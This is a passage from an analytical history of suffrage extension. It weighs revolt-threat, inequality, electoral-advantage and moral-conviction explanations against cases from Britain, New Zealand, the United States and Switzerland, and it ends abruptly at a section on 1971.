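Przeworski's data in *Conquered or Granted?* cover the whole world, except for countries such as the United States, where the rules differed from state to state. He measures the threat by riots and strikes at home, and concludes that the poorer classes fought their way into representative institutions. According to Aidt and Jensen, he tests the threat account only for the period after the First World War and, to keep as many cases as possible, compares unrest and reform without allowing for other factors. Something that caused both strikes and reform, such as an economic crisis, could therefore explain part of his result. But the two studies measure the threat differently and have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

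Aidt and Jensen and Przeworski also examine whether war leads to wider suffrage, as the British vote of 1917 might suggest. In Aidt and Jensen's data, being at war added 3.2 to 4.3 points to the electorate but had no significant effect on the timing of reforms. Przeworski found that the size of a country's armed forces never mattered. The evidence that governments gave men the vote in return for fighting is therefore weaker than the evidence about revolt.

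This evidence does not directly show what the people who extended the vote were thinking. Aidt and Jensen point out that a revolution abroad may help the reformers within an elite rather than frighten the whole elite. The reformers can tell their colleagues that refusal is dangerous, or threaten to encourage a revolt themselves. They might want a wider franchise out of party interest or principle, and the statistics would look the same. The Swedish Liberals and Social Democrats were in roughly this position in 1918.

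News of a revolution might spread ideas as well as fear. To test this, Aidt and Jensen took a list of about 370 "authors of liberty", including John Stuart Mill and Victor Hugo, and counted how many from each country were alive each year, at home or abroad. Countries with more of these authors had somewhat larger electorates, but the relationship was not statistically significant, and controlling for the number of authors did not shrink the effect of revolutions. This is weak evidence against the moral-persuasion account, because the number of famous liberals is a poor guide to what members of a parliament believed.

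Aidt and Jensen test the other accounts even less stringently. They use urbanisation as a proxy for the demand for public goods, and it made no clear difference. Their data do not measure which party expected to benefit from new voters, although this was decisive for the details of the 1867 and 1907 reforms. Party competition may also favour reform in some countries and hinder it in others, in which case an average across countries would hide its effect. Aidt and Jensen say they did not design their study to test these alternatives.

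### Landowners and rising industrialists

The threat account assumes that excluded people want to take money from the rich. Ansell and Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratisation* that the groups who pushed for the vote were often getting rich and wanted to stop the government from taking their money. An undemocratic government can raise taxes or seize property as it likes. People whose wealth is growing have the most to lose from this and are best able to resist.

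Their model has a landed elite that governs, a smaller industrial middle class than the mass of the population, and the masses, who have no part in the basic version of the game. The middle class rebels if

p(U_P − U_A) > c

Here p is the middle class's chance of winning a rebellion, U_P is its welfare if it sets taxes itself, U_A is its welfare if the elite continues to tax it, and c is the cost of fighting. When industry grows, the middle class becomes richer compared with the landowners, so p rises. It also has more income to protect, so U_P − U_A rises. Concentrated landownership has the opposite effects. Landowners who expect to lose a rebellion may share power without one.

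On this argument, income inequality should make democracy more likely, and unequal landholding should make it less likely. In China in 1880, nearly everyone was equally poor, and the Gini coefficient of income inequality was 0.24. In Britain in 1867 it was 0.51, because the middle classes had moved far ahead of the poor. Sweden's rose from 0.44 to 0.49 in the late nineteenth century, before the country became a democracy.

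Ansell and Samuels tested the prediction on data for 1850 to 1993, with income figures for up to 55 countries. They counted a country as democratic if at least half its men could vote. To measure rural inequality, they multiplied the share of farmland not worked by family farms by the share of people living outside towns. Going from nearly the lowest income inequality to nearly the highest made a transition to democracy four to six times more likely in a given year. The same change in rural inequality made it eight to twelve times less likely. Both effects appeared mainly in moves from full autocracy to partial democracy, which is consistent with the middle class wanting protection more than it wanted everyone to vote.

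Ansell and Samuels's results held when they compared each country with itself over time. When they also controlled for worldwide conditions in each year, neither kind of inequality had a statistically significant effect. They cannot tell whether this is because a third of the cases had dropped out of the analysis. Their evidence for the post-war period is also weaker.

Their argument fits the British reform of 1832, which gave the vote to property owners but not to labourers, and it resembles Cox, Fresh and Saiegh's view that taxpayers wanted control over what the state did with their money. Germany fits less well. Income inequality rose there for decades without bringing parliamentary government, perhaps because leading industrialists were allied with the landowners and did not need it to protect their property.

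The argument still relies on the threat of revolt, because the middle class in the model gets its way by being able to win a fight. But it changes who makes the threat and what they want. Aidt and Jensen, who used the same historical income data, found that more unequal countries responded less to revolutions abroad. Both findings could be right if inequality leads rising groups to push harder for power but also makes elites more afraid to share it with the poor during a crisis.

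### Whether the poor gained

If extending the vote was a promise of money to the poor, the poor should have received more money afterwards. Acemoglu and Robinson find signs that they did. Lindert's figures show no redistribution in Sweden before 1920 and a sharp rise afterwards. In Germany the large increase came in the 1920s, under the new republic. After France returned to votes for all men, central government spending rose from 9.4 percent of national income in 1872 to 12.4 percent in 1880. The share of income going to the richest tenth fell from about 50 percent in 1870 to 45 percent in 1890.

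Acemoglu, Robinson and colleagues (2013) found mixed results in a much larger study, *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, which compared 184 countries between 1960 and 2010. In the long run, tax revenue as a share of national income was about 16 percent higher in countries that became democratic, equivalent to a rise from 20 percent to about 23. More children also went to secondary school, but they found no robust effect on income inequality.

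Acemoglu and colleagues suggest several reasons. The rich may keep control after they lose their monopoly of the vote, by lobbying, capturing political parties, or threatening a coup or moving their money abroad. Middle-class voters may direct the new spending to themselves. Democracy may also open jobs and businesses to people the old regime had kept out, some of whom then become much richer than others, as happened in South Africa after apartheid. In support of the first reason, they find that inequality tended to rise after democratisation in countries where a few people owned most of the land. They warn that their inequality data are poor and that they are looking for robust correlations, not estimating what democracy caused.

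These results do not refute the threat account of the nineteenth century. Many of the countries in the study were dictatorships that collapsed, so no electorate was deciding whether to admit others. The account also requires only that the poor expected to gain from the vote when they accepted it. But if the rich can often protect their incomes after everyone has the vote, then extending it is a less reliable promise than the model assumes, and people who could revolt had less reason to settle for the vote.

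Later spending also doesn't show why an elite gave way. In *Conquered or Granted?*, Przeworski objects that writers who attribute redistribution to an earlier suffrage reform choose the time lag based on which years have data, so they cannot establish that the reform caused the redistribution. Sweden's Conservatives may have accepted higher taxes in 1918 in exchange for peace, or they may have expected to resist them in parliament and then lost.

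## Votes for women and what politicians expected to gain

Sweden's Conservatives gave way in 1918 because they feared crowds of workers. Women seldom frightened a government in this way. Some British campaigners broke windows and set fire to empty buildings before 1914, but they stopped when the war began, and Parliament did not give women the vote until 1918. Ministers may have worried that the attacks would resume, but few people can have expected them to bring down the state. Votes for women are therefore a good test of the explanations that do not rely on fear.

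Admitting women also put existing voters' money at less risk than admitting the poor. If each of the 101 voters in the median-voter example is a man whose wife now gets the vote and wants the same tax rate as he does, the household with the middle income is still the same, so the tax rate does not change. This is why Acemoglu and Robinson thought that changed values could explain women's suffrage in Britain. But wives who voted like their husbands would not have helped any party, so politicians could gain from women's own votes only if they expected women to vote differently from men.

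### Mill's amendment of 1867

The philosopher and Liberal MP John Stuart Mill put women's suffrage to a vote before any party had an interest in it. On 20 May 1867, three days after Disraeli accepted Hodgkinson's amendment, Mill proposed changing the word "man" to "person" in one clause of the reform bill. This would have given the vote to women who met the same property rules as men. In practice that meant single women and widows, because a wife's property generally belonged to her husband.

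Mill promised members that extending the vote to women could "excite no party or class feeling" (Hansard, *HC Deb 20 May 1867 vol 187 cc779-852*). He said that women who did not care about politics would vote as their male relatives advised, and that all classes would benefit about equally. He admitted that one practical argument was missing, because women "do not hold great meetings in the Parks", as the Reform League had done in Hyde Park two weeks earlier. By Mill's description, then, there was no revolt to avoid and no party advantage to win, so R and E were both zero in the inequality for comparing cases.

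The remaining case for women's suffrage rested on justice. Mill argued that Parliament needed a reason, either personal unfitness or public danger, to deny one person what it gave to another. Women who managed estates, businesses and schools were plainly fit to vote, and they paid the same taxes as men with the same property.

Few of his opponents answered this. Edward Karslake, a Conservative, said no woman in Essex had asked him to support the change, and spent much of his speech on married women, whom the amendment did not cover. Samuel Laing said he trusted the instinct of nine people in ten, women included, over Mill's logic. Another member joked that two young ladies had told him they would vote for whoever gave them the best diamond earrings. Mill declined to withdraw the amendment, saying he was too pleased with the speeches against it.

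Mill lost by 196 votes to 73. Most of his supporters were Liberals, but Rix (2025), in *‘The only really important public service I performed’*, also counts a dozen Conservatives. Some members seem to have changed their minds because of the argument. George Denman, who voted with Mill, told the House that he had arrived undecided and would support him unless he heard a better case against him. John Bright, a leading Radical, also voted for the amendment, though according to Mill he had been "decidedly against us" ten days before. The Spectator's *Mr. Mill's Case for Women* doubted that owning property showed a woman's fitness to vote, but conceded that the 73 votes had turned women's suffrage from a joke into a subject for reasonable discussion.

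Individual converts were easily lost. Many of Mill's supporters lost their seats in 1868, as he did, and only 19 of them voted for the first women's suffrage bill in 1870. Bright changed his mind again and voted against women's suffrage in 1876. But new supporters more than replaced them. In the mid-1870s the campaign's own paper, the Women's Suffrage Journal, reported a vote in which 187 members opposed a suffrage bill and the majority against it fell from 67 to 35. About 150 members therefore supported it, twice Mill's total. They included the Conservative J. W. Henley, who had voted against Mill and later became a steady supporter, according to a speaker in an 1878 debate recorded in Hansard.

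Opponents in both parties had sent urgent appeals to members before the vote, so neither party was united. After 1870 supporters introduced suffrage bills almost every year, according to UK Parliament's *John Stuart Mill Amendment*, but kept losing. They had persuaded a large minority of the Commons within ten years, but their arguments had not given any government a reason to use its time and majority on the issue. Women waited more than forty more years for the parliamentary vote.

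They did win a smaller reform quickly. In 1869 John Bright's younger brother Jacob secured women's right to vote in municipal elections. Dawn Teele points out that governments often allowed women to vote locally first, either to put off a larger demand or to see how women would behave as voters.

### Four routes to the vote

Teele sorts countries by how women gained the vote. In only some of them did an existing male electorate have to share its power.

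| Route | Share of countries | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 44% | Some or all men already had the vote, and women gained it later |
| Imposed | 28% | A colonial power or an occupying army required it |
| Universal | 15% | Women and men gained the vote together, in the first extension |
| Hybrid | 14% | Some men voted early on, and a new constitution, often after a dictatorship, admitted everyone |

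Her data cover 177 countries, so somewhat fewer than eighty took the gradual route. She limits her explanation to these countries and does not claim that women's suffrage had a single cause everywhere.

Teele argues that, on the gradual route, women gained the vote when two conditions were met. Politicians had to face serious competition, because a party sure of winning has no reason to change the electorate. Some party with power also had to believe that women would, on average, support it. The suffrage movement helped create that belief. Its meetings, petitions and membership gave politicians information about what women wanted, and its organisation could bring the new voters to the polls.

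A legislature could refuse women the vote one year and accept it the next if an election was approaching and a vulnerable party needed support, as Teele thinks happened with Québec's Liberals in 1939. Hope of electoral gain also explains why conservatives passed so many of these reforms. In the 32 countries where Teele could identify who was in power, the leaders were divided almost evenly between left, centre and right. Chilean conservatives believed that the Catholic Church had a "feminine reserve" of loyal women who could not yet vote. In Canada in 1917–18, conservatives acted partly because they saw the reform coming and wanted the credit for it, much as Disraeli had in 1867.

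The size of the suffrage movement is harder to treat as an independent cause. Teele argues that well-off women, who had the time and education to lead a campaign, were less willing to lead one where all men could already vote, because any extension would then have to include poor women. Weak movements may therefore reflect the same class conflicts that made politicians cautious. Turkey gave women the vote without a large campaign at home, so a mass movement was not always necessary.

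### New Zealand in 1893

New Zealand was the first self-governing country to let all adult women vote in parliamentary elections. Bills in 1878 and 1879 would have admitted only women who paid local taxes or owned property. From 1891 to 1893 the lower house passed a wider bill every year by a comfortable margin, but the upper house, the Legislative Council, rejected the 1891 and 1892 bills.

Both sides had firm ideas about how women would vote. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol, led the 1893 petition. Nearly 32,000 women signed it, almost a quarter of the adult women in New Zealand, according to EBSCO. The liquor trade expected women to vote for its opponents and petitioned the Legislative Council to reject the bill. NZHistory's *What happened that day?* describes how suffragists responded with mass rallies and many telegrams to members.

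The premier, Richard Seddon, was on the side of the liquor trade and tried to have the bill defeated in the Council. Two opposition councillors who had always voted against women's suffrage were so annoyed by his interference that they switched sides to embarrass him, and the bill passed by 20 votes to 18. If they had voted as before, it would have failed by the same margin.

The result supports Teele's account of the movement better than her account of the parties. The petitions and the liquor trade's alarm gave politicians plenty of information about how women were likely to vote. But the leader of the governing party opposed the reform, and the deciding votes came from men who wanted to humiliate him and had not been seeking women's support. The lower house's vote is also weaker evidence of support than it looks, because members could vote for a popular bill expecting the Council to reject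 it. Nobody knows how many did.

Women quickly showed that they wanted the vote. Registration closed six weeks after the bill became law, but 109,461 women enrolled, about 80 percent of those eligible, according to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia. Around two thirds of all adult women voted that November. Seddon's Liberals won the election with more seats than before, so he had probably been wrong to expect women's votes to hurt him. The Act still barred women from Parliament, and they could not stand for election until 1919.

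### Britain in 1918

Britain's 1918 reform gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, but only to women over thirty who met a property qualification, either in their own right or through their husbands. Teele explains such limits as conservative parties' terms for agreeing to reform. If they could not prevent a reform, they tried to restrict it to women who might support them or would at least favour stability. Norway had also begun, in 1907, by giving the vote only to women with property.

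The age limit also kept women a minority of voters. Britain had more adult women than men, and the war had widened the gap, so equal terms would have given women most of the votes. In the median-voter example, existing voters lost almost nothing because husbands and wives wanted the same things. Politicians who insisted on an age limit cannot have been sure that husbands and wives agreed.

The age limit excluded many of the young women who had worked in munitions factories, which makes it doubtful that the vote was a reward for women's work in the war, as many people believed. Aidt and Jensen measured the electorate by the share of men who could vote, so their findings on war are weak evidence about votes for women.

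Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the reform to changed social values, which fits the long rise in support after 1867. This does not explain why the reform came in 1918, when many MPs had supported the principle for decades, or why Parliament set women's voting age at thirty. If MPs had simply come to think that excluding women was wrong, they would have had no reason to exclude women of 25. Changed values seem to have made the reform acceptable, while bargaining between parties determined its terms.

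The compromise of 1918, which set a higher voting age for women, lasted until 1928, when Parliament gave women the vote on equal terms with men. In the debate recorded in Hansard, a member who wanted to amend the 1928 bill accepted that the inequality of 1918 "could not permanently be maintained". The compromise had not provided the lasting settlement that mid-Victorian politicians had looked for.

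### Were votes or values decisive?

Przeworski cautiously agrees with Teele about women, writing in *Conquered or Granted?* that extensions of the vote to them "seem to have resulted" from electoral considerations. His caution is appropriate because researchers can count strikes but have no similar record of what party leaders expected from people who had never voted. Himmelfarb's warning about explanations that are too easy to construct applies here too.

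Castillo, in *Motivation Alignment, Historical Cleavages, and Women’s Suffrage in Latin America*, challenges the electoral explanation more directly. She studied the region's early reforms, before the Second World War, and argues that politicians considered both how women would vote and how voting would affect men's authority over women. She argues that reform came only when both considerations favoured it.

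Castillo's argument exposes a weakness in the inequality R + E + G + aB > C. Because the inequality adds its terms together, a large enough electoral gain can outweigh any amount of distaste for the newcomers. If she is right, no electoral gain could do this in these countries, and a party that disliked what women's voting implied would turn down votes it expected to win. Changed values would then be necessary for reform but not sufficient. This fits Britain as well, where support in principle grew for fifty years before Parliament acted.

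### Allies who already have the vote

The electoral explanations so far concern the votes women would cast. Corrine McConnaughy argues in *Bringing Politics Back In*, the opening chapter of her study of the American suffrage movement, that the votes of existing male voters mattered more. She distinguishes two ways electoral pressure can widen the franchise.

In *strategic enfranchisement*, a party gives a group the vote because it expects the group's support. One example is the Fifteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution, ratified in 1870, which barred states from denying the vote on grounds of race. The Republicans had won several Northern states narrowly in 1868 and expected freed black men in the South to vote for them. They also held about three quarters of the House of Representatives and nearly four fifths of the Senate, enough to pass the amendment without their opponents'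 votes.

McConnaughy thinks parties rarely meet all the conditions for extending the vote to gain supporters. A party has to be insecure enough to need new voters, strong enough to change the law, and confident that the newcomers will stay loyal. Black men in 1868 looked like a group that would vote together, but women did not, because they belonged to every class and were commonly expected to vote as the men in their families did, if they voted at all.

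In *programmatic enfranchisement*, politicians give a group the vote because existing voters demand it. Suppose a legislator won his last election by 5,200 votes to 4,800, and 1,000 of his supporters belong to a farmers' organisation that wants votes for women. If he opposes the reform and 250 of them switch to his rival, he loses by 4,950 to 5,050. He has good reason to support the reform, provided that he would not lose as many voters by doing so, even if women would later divide their votes exactly as men do.

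The electoral gain, E, can therefore come entirely from existing voters. An excluded group can have electoral leverage if enough voters will change their votes on its behalf. A voter's concern for the group, aB, then becomes a gain or loss of votes for the politician, even if he does not care about the group himself.

Concern has to be strong enough to decide how people vote, however. McConnaughy argues that politicians ignore token endorsements and respond to organisations that have shown they can sway voters. Small parties are especially useful allies because their election results show how many people are willing to desert the main parties. A few of their members can also hold the balance of power in a divided legislature and block business, such as the choice of a speaker. She finds this kind of politics in Illinois, which gave women the vote in presidential elections in 1913.

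The western states where women first gained full voting rights, Wyoming in 1890, Colorado in 1893, and Utah and Idaho in 1896, offer some support. When Colorado's women won the vote, the state had a governor from the Populists, a new party backed by discontented farmers. But a simpler explanation is that men outnumbered women in the Mountain states, so they gave up less power by sharing the vote. If there were three men for every two women, men would still have 60 percent of the votes. The explanations are compatible because the first concerns what politicians gained and the second concerns the power male voters gave up.

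The allies usually wanted something in return. American suffragists could offer money, political skills and campaign workers, which small parties lacked. Trade unions wanted to keep the loyalty of their members who could not vote. In 1912 Britain's largest suffrage society, led by Millicent Fawcett, began raising money for Labour candidates and helping them campaign. McConnaughy concludes that a small, well-funded movement can do better than a large one if it is willing to spend its resources on other people's causes. Women therefore had some leverage even without the vote, but a group with nothing to offer its allies would depend entirely on their convictions.

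McConnaughy is sceptical of appeals to legislators' own convictions. Campaigners have to persuade legislators one at a time and start again when they leave, whereas a legislator's successor faces the same demand from voters. The record of those who backed Mill in 1867 supports her point about turnover, although the growing vote in the 1870s shows that convictions could also spread to new members.

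McConnaughy's two models are often hard to tell apart in practice. New Zealand politicians who supported the reform may have wanted women's votes, or they may have wanted to keep the votes of men who opposed the liquor trade. She notes that even when only one party supports a reform, that party may be responding to its existing supporters.

### Wives, daughters and strangers

Unlike most excluded groups, women had allies within their own families, since every male voter had a mother and most had a wife, sisters or daughters. In the earlier example of the £10 cost, an incumbent needed to value a newcomer's pound at only a thousandth of their own to favour extension, and most men presumably valued their wives' welfare far more than that. Campaigners could also make their case to Members at home, through their families.

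Several of Mill's supporters had close ties to the movement. The wives of Viscount Amberley and Peter Taylor had signed the first mass petition for women's suffrage in 1866. Henry Fawcett had married Millicent Garrett, the future leader of the suffrage society, less than a month before the vote. These examples cannot show that marriage changed anyone's mind, because Fawcett said in the debate that he had learnt his politics from Mill, and reformers may have married other reformers.

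Most of the 196 men who voted against Mill must also have cared about women in their families. Affection made it easy for them to believe that women were already safe. In the inequality, this means the weight a is high but the benefit B is close to zero. Mill told the Commons that people said the same of every group without the vote. Employers claimed to represent their workers, and no reformer accepted that.

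He then described how men had used the power they held on women's behalf. Christ's Hospital, a charity school founded for both sexes, was educating 1,100 boys and 26 girls. Men who beat their wives to death received sentences no harsher than those of some thieves. The law let a husband take everything his wife earned. Rich fathers protected their own daughters' property through private contracts called marriage settlements, but they had left the law in place for women whose fathers could not afford one.

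The settlements are the most telling of these examples because they show men acting on real concern for their daughters without helping other women. Family feeling is for particular people, and a man who can protect them privately has less reason to change the law for everyone else. A settlement also required him to give up much less than sharing political power would have.

Family ties alone cannot explain the timing either, since men had always had wives and daughters. Mill argued that these ties had changed. He spoke of a "silent domestic revolution" in which educated men and women had begun to spend their lives together, and a wife had become her husband's closest friend and often his most trusted adviser. A man who discussed politics with his wife every evening would find it harder to believe that she was unfit to vote. If Mill was right, this is one way the social values that Acemoglu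 and Robinson rely on could have changed, but it depended on daily contact with voters, which strangers did not have.

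## When existing voters decided directly, in the United States and Switzerland

Between 1865 and 1868, white men in the northern United States voted repeatedly on whether to share the franchise with Black Americans, with whom most of them had little or no contact. A century later, Swiss men voted on whether to share it with their wives and daughters, who could argue their case at home. Because the existing voters decided these questions themselves, the results show what they wanted more directly than a vote in a parliament can.

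### Northern voters and Black suffrage, 1865–1868

Black men voted soon after independence in several states that later took the right away, including Pennsylvania and New Jersey. In 1790, three of the 13 state constitutions barred people of colour from voting, and 20 of 26 did so by 1840, according to *Bringing Politics Back In*. The conventions and legislatures that dropped property qualifications for white men tended to take the vote from Black men at the same time, as Bateman shows in *Disenfranchising Democracy*, and the same people were usually the keenest supporters of both changes.

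When the Civil War ended in 1865, Black men could vote on equal terms only in five New England states, which were home to 6 percent of the North's Black population. New York required Black men, but not white men, to own property worth $250 in order to vote. In 1855 only 100 of New York City's 11,840 Black inhabitants voted.

Republicans, Abraham Lincoln's party, then put Black suffrage to the voters in one state after another. Crum's *The Unabridged Fifteenth Amendment* lists the votes from these years. The table's last column gives the Black share of the population in the 1870 census, a rough guide to how many new voters each proposal would have added.

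| Place | Date | Voted yes (%) | Black residents, 1870 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado Territory | 1865 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Connecticut | October 1865 | 45 | 1.8 |
| Wisconsin | November 1865 | 46 | 0.2 |
| Minnesota | November 1865 | 45 | 0.2 |
| Washington, D.C. | December 1865 | under 1 | 33 |
| Ohio | October 1867 | 46 | 2.4 |
| Kansas | November 1867 | 35 | 4.7 |
| Minnesota | November 1867 | 49 | 0.2 |
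| Missouri | November 1868 | 43 | 6.9 |
| Iowa | November 1868 | 57 | 0.5 |
| Minnesota | November 1868 | 57 | 0.2 |

Nebraska's voters also refused, in 1866. Only voters in Iowa and Minnesota approved Black suffrage, and both states had very few Black residents. Minnesota had 759 in 1870, and even if all of them had been adult men, they would have added only about one percent to the 70,000 votes cast in the state's 1868 referendum. In the District of Columbia, by contrast, Black people made up a third of the population, and almost none of Washington's white voters supported the change.

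Existing voters risked little power by extending the vote to a small group, but they did not always do so. Wisconsin had as few Black residents as Minnesota, yet its voters rejected Black suffrage in 1865. Colorado's voters rejected it by nine to one. Fear of losing power cannot explain these results, because Black voters could hardly have decided an election in either place. Nor did white voters object to new voters in general. In the 1840s and 1850s, Wisconsin, Michigan and Indiana had given the vote to immigrants who had only declared an intention to become citizens. In Ohio, thousands of European immigrants helped decide whether Black Americans could vote (Mach 2022, *Immigrant Voters, Party Politics, and Black Suffrage in Reconstruction Ohio*).

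The inequality R + E + G + aB > C can describe this attitude only if a, the weight an incumbent gives to the newcomers' benefit, can be negative. A white voter who resented Black men as political equals would count their gain as his own loss, so the more the vote was worth to them, the more he would oppose it. Campaigners then had to overcome hostility, which is harder than overcoming indifference, before concern for the excluded could add to support for extending the vote.

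### Why Iowa and Minnesota said yes

In 1857 Iowa's voters had rejected Black suffrage by about nine to one. Eleven years later 57 percent of them approved it.

In Minnesota, the placement of the Black suffrage amendment on the ballot helped it. Its Republican backers had it put on the general party ballot in a presidential year, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *African American Suffrage in Minnesota, 1868*. As a result, 97 percent of those who voted for president also voted on suffrage, while two other referendums on a separate ballot drew less than 70 percent. Almost 44,000 Minnesotans voted for the Republican, Ulysses S. Grant, and nearly 40,000 of them supported the amendment. Some of these men presumably followed their party without feeling strongly about suffrage.

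The war had also changed many voters' views. Weaver (2022), in *Let Our Ballots Secure What Our Bullets Have Won*, argues that service in the Union army made white soldiers more willing to accept Black citizens. Few had enlisted to end slavery, but they saw it first-hand, suffered heavily in a war against slaveholders, and worked with Black labourers, scouts and more than 180,000 Black soldiers. One white soldier wrote that "the slaves have been our only friends". Many came to believe that Black Americans had earned new rights by their loyalty.

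To test this, Weaver compared townships in Iowa and Wisconsin that had sent many men to the army with townships that had sent few, measuring how much support for Black suffrage rose between the 1857 referendums and those held after the war. Support rose about 31 percentage points more among veterans than among men who had stayed at home. When he used only townships whose electorates had changed little in size, the difference was about 22 points.

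Nobody recorded how individual soldiers voted, so Weaver inferred their votes from township totals. Civilians in places that sent many soldiers might also have changed their minds, which would make the veterans' change look larger than it was. He calculated that this effect would have to be very large to explain the whole result. Republicans might also have been more likely to enlist and to follow their party on suffrage. But the difference remained in townships where almost nobody had voted Republican or for Black suffrage in 1857. Wisconsin's Republican convention had also declined to endorse suffrage before the 1865 vote.

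Weaver estimates that veterans made up nearly 24 percent of eligible northern voters by 1870. If the same was true of Iowa, a difference of 31 points among them would have added about seven points to the statewide yes vote. Without those seven points, the measure, which passed with 57 percent, would have narrowly failed. A difference of 22 points would have added about five, and the measure would have passed without them. Either way, most of the rise in support since 1857 must have come from other causes, including civilians who changed their minds, new settlers and the Republicans' decision to back the reform.

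None of the other three accounts explains the veterans' votes. The veterans had no reason to fear a revolt by a few thousand Black residents, most held no office, and they could not expect better public services such as drains in return. They were persuaded by the argument about what Black Americans had done in the war. Weaver sampled 20 Republican newspapers in Wisconsin from 1865 and found that 85 percent argued that Black men had earned the vote through loyalty, while only 35 percent presented Black suffrage as a way to keep former rebels out of power.

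### Going round the voters

Four of the places that refused Black suffrage had to accept it within about a year. In January 1867 Congress banned racial voting rules in the District of Columbia and in the federal territories, including Colorado. In February it made Black suffrage a condition of Nebraska's admission as a state, over President Andrew Johnson's veto. In Wisconsin, the state supreme court ruled in 1866, only months after voters had rejected Black suffrage, that an 1849 measure had already approved it. The measure had won more yes votes than no votes, but officials had treated it as a failure because so many people at that election had not voted on it. Ezekiel Gillespie, a leader of Milwaukee's Black community, had brought the case after trying to register.

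The largest extension came in the defeated South. Under the First Reconstruction Act of March 1867, Congress placed ten states under military rule and made them write new constitutions, with Black men voting for the delegates. Crum reports that the Act gave the vote to about 80 percent of the country's Black men, who made up a majority of voters in five states. White northerners tolerated Black suffrage in the South while refusing it at home (Smithsonian Magazine, 2021). They lost no power themselves, since the new voters would dilute the power of former Confederates.

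By January 1869 Black men could vote in twenty of the 37 states. The next month Congress approved the Fifteenth Amendment, which banned racial voting rules nationwide. Three quarters of the states had to ratify it, and their legislatures did so without asking the voters. The Republicans' 1868 national platform had promised to leave suffrage in the loyal states to the people of those states, but the party broke that promise within months of winning the election.

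The Fifteenth Amendment took effect in 1870 and gave Black men the vote in seventeen northern and border states. In four of these states, Connecticut, Ohio, Kansas and Missouri, voters had recently rejected Black suffrage, but their legislatures ratified the amendment. Congress also required four southern states to ratify it before it would readmit them. Crum (2022) describes the amendment as the first part of the Constitution that clearly owed its ratification to Black men's votes, so people who had just gained the vote helped extend it to others.

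### Party interest and conviction

Republican politicians had much more to gain than Republican voters did. Before the war, a southern state's seats in Congress depended on its free population plus three fifths of its slaves. Now that everyone counted in full, the South would return with more seats than before. If only white men voted there, nearly all of those seats would go to the Democrats.

Even small numbers of Black voters mattered in the North, where elections were close. In October 1867, Ohio's voters rejected Black suffrage by about 38,000 votes and, on the same day, elected a Republican governor by fewer than 3,000. Ohio had perhaps 15,000 Black men of voting age, nearly all of whom could be expected to vote Republican. In the border states, where slavery had survived until the war, Black men were a much larger share of the potential electorate. Added Republican votes might decide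 whether a legislator kept his seat, but they brought an ordinary Republican voter little benefit.

Historians still disagree about the balance of motives. Crum notes that William Gillette thought the amendment's main purpose was to win Black votes in the North, while LaWanda and John Cox emphasised the ideological commitment of the party's radical wing. Weaver makes four objections to a purely electoral explanation:

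1. Republicans needed southern allies from the start, but they came to suffrage slowly and reluctantly.
2. They could have built an all-white alliance with southern Unionists and Democrats who had supported the war. President Johnson and many conservative Republicans tried to do so in 1865 and 1866.
3. Party leaders feared that Black suffrage would cost them white votes in the North, and the failed referendums gave them good reason.
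4. Local activists pressed for reform before national leaders did. In Iowa they voted it onto the party's 1865 platform against the leaders' wishes.

The second objection is the strongest. Electoral need explains why Republicans wanted new supporters, but they could have looked for them among white southerners. Antislavery conviction, and anger at southern legislatures that had restored something close to slavery, helped rule that out. Veterans' convictions also mattered electorally. This is McConnaughy's programmatic route, in which existing voters demand that another group be given the vote. Weaver finds that Republican legislators in Iowa with more veterans in their districts were more likely to support votes for all Black men over a limited version.

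Conviction alone, however, had won only two referendums. Party interest then extended the reform to places where most white voters still opposed it, and the reform depended on that interest afterwards.

### How southern states took the vote away

Congress rejected broader versions of the Fifteenth Amendment that would also have banned education and property tests for voting. Some members wanted states to be able to use such tests against Irish or Chinese immigrants. Radical Republicans warned that southern states would use them against Black voters.

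The danger was small while federal officials and soldiers protected elections. But President Rutherford Hayes withdrew the last troops guarding southern state governments in 1877, and the Supreme Court had already narrowed the federal government's power to prosecute those who attacked voters. The House passed a bill for federal supervision of elections in 1890, but the Senate abandoned it in 1891. Democrats repealed most of the remaining enforcement laws in 1894.

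Starting with Mississippi in 1890, southern states adopted voting rules that did not mention race, such as poll taxes and literacy tests that officials could apply as they liked. Grandfather clauses exempted men whose ancestors had been able to vote, which protected poor and illiterate white men. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 5,000 in 1900. Many of the men who lost the vote had been voting for thirty years.

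The southern case contradicts Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption that an extension is permanent. Black men already had the vote and were a majority in some states, but violence and fraud kept many from voting, and the groups that had once defended them stopped doing so. By the late 1890s the Republicans could win national elections comfortably without the South, so they had little electoral reason to protect Black voters there.

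Moral support was no more reliable. The Grand Army of the Republic, the largest organisation of Union veterans, admitted Black members and buried them alongside white ones. Yet it did not respond when Black veterans in the South asked it to oppose lynching and segregation. White veterans could sincerely believe that Black men had earned the vote and still not risk their own interests to defend it.

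Black southerners did not get effective protection until the Voting Rights Act of 1965, nearly a century after the Fifteenth Amendment. The act required places with a record of low registration to get federal approval before changing their election rules. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula that identified these places, and several of them soon proposed new voting laws. An extension of the vote lasts only while someone with power is willing to defend it, and the new voters' own votes may not be enough to protect it.

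### Swiss men refuse in 1959

Swiss men were deciding whether to give the vote to people they knew well. Campaigners had asked for women's suffrage since the nineteenth century. Between 1919 and 1921, men in six cantons (Swiss states) voted against it. In 1929 the campaigners presented the government with a petition of almost 250,000 signatures, but it had no effect.

The Swiss constitution can change only if a majority of voters and a majority of cantons agree. The government proposed women's suffrage in 1957 and Parliament approved it the next year. Some opponents in Parliament reportedly let it through because they expected a heavy defeat by the voters to end the debate, much as members of New Zealand's lower house may have relied on the upper house to stop their bill. On 1 February 1959 men rejected the proposal by 654,939 votes to 323,727, or 67 percent to 33. Only the French-speaking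 cantons of Vaud, Neuchâtel and Geneva voted yes.

The Social Democrats, the smaller Alliance of Independents and the communist Party of Labour recommended a yes vote. The Farmers' Party recommended a no vote, and the two large parties of the centre and right, the Radicals and the Catholic Conservatives, left their supporters to decide. An association of women also campaigned against the reform. Its campaign gave men a reason to think that women did not want the vote, so B, the newcomers' benefit in the inequality, looked close to zero.

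### What changed by 1971

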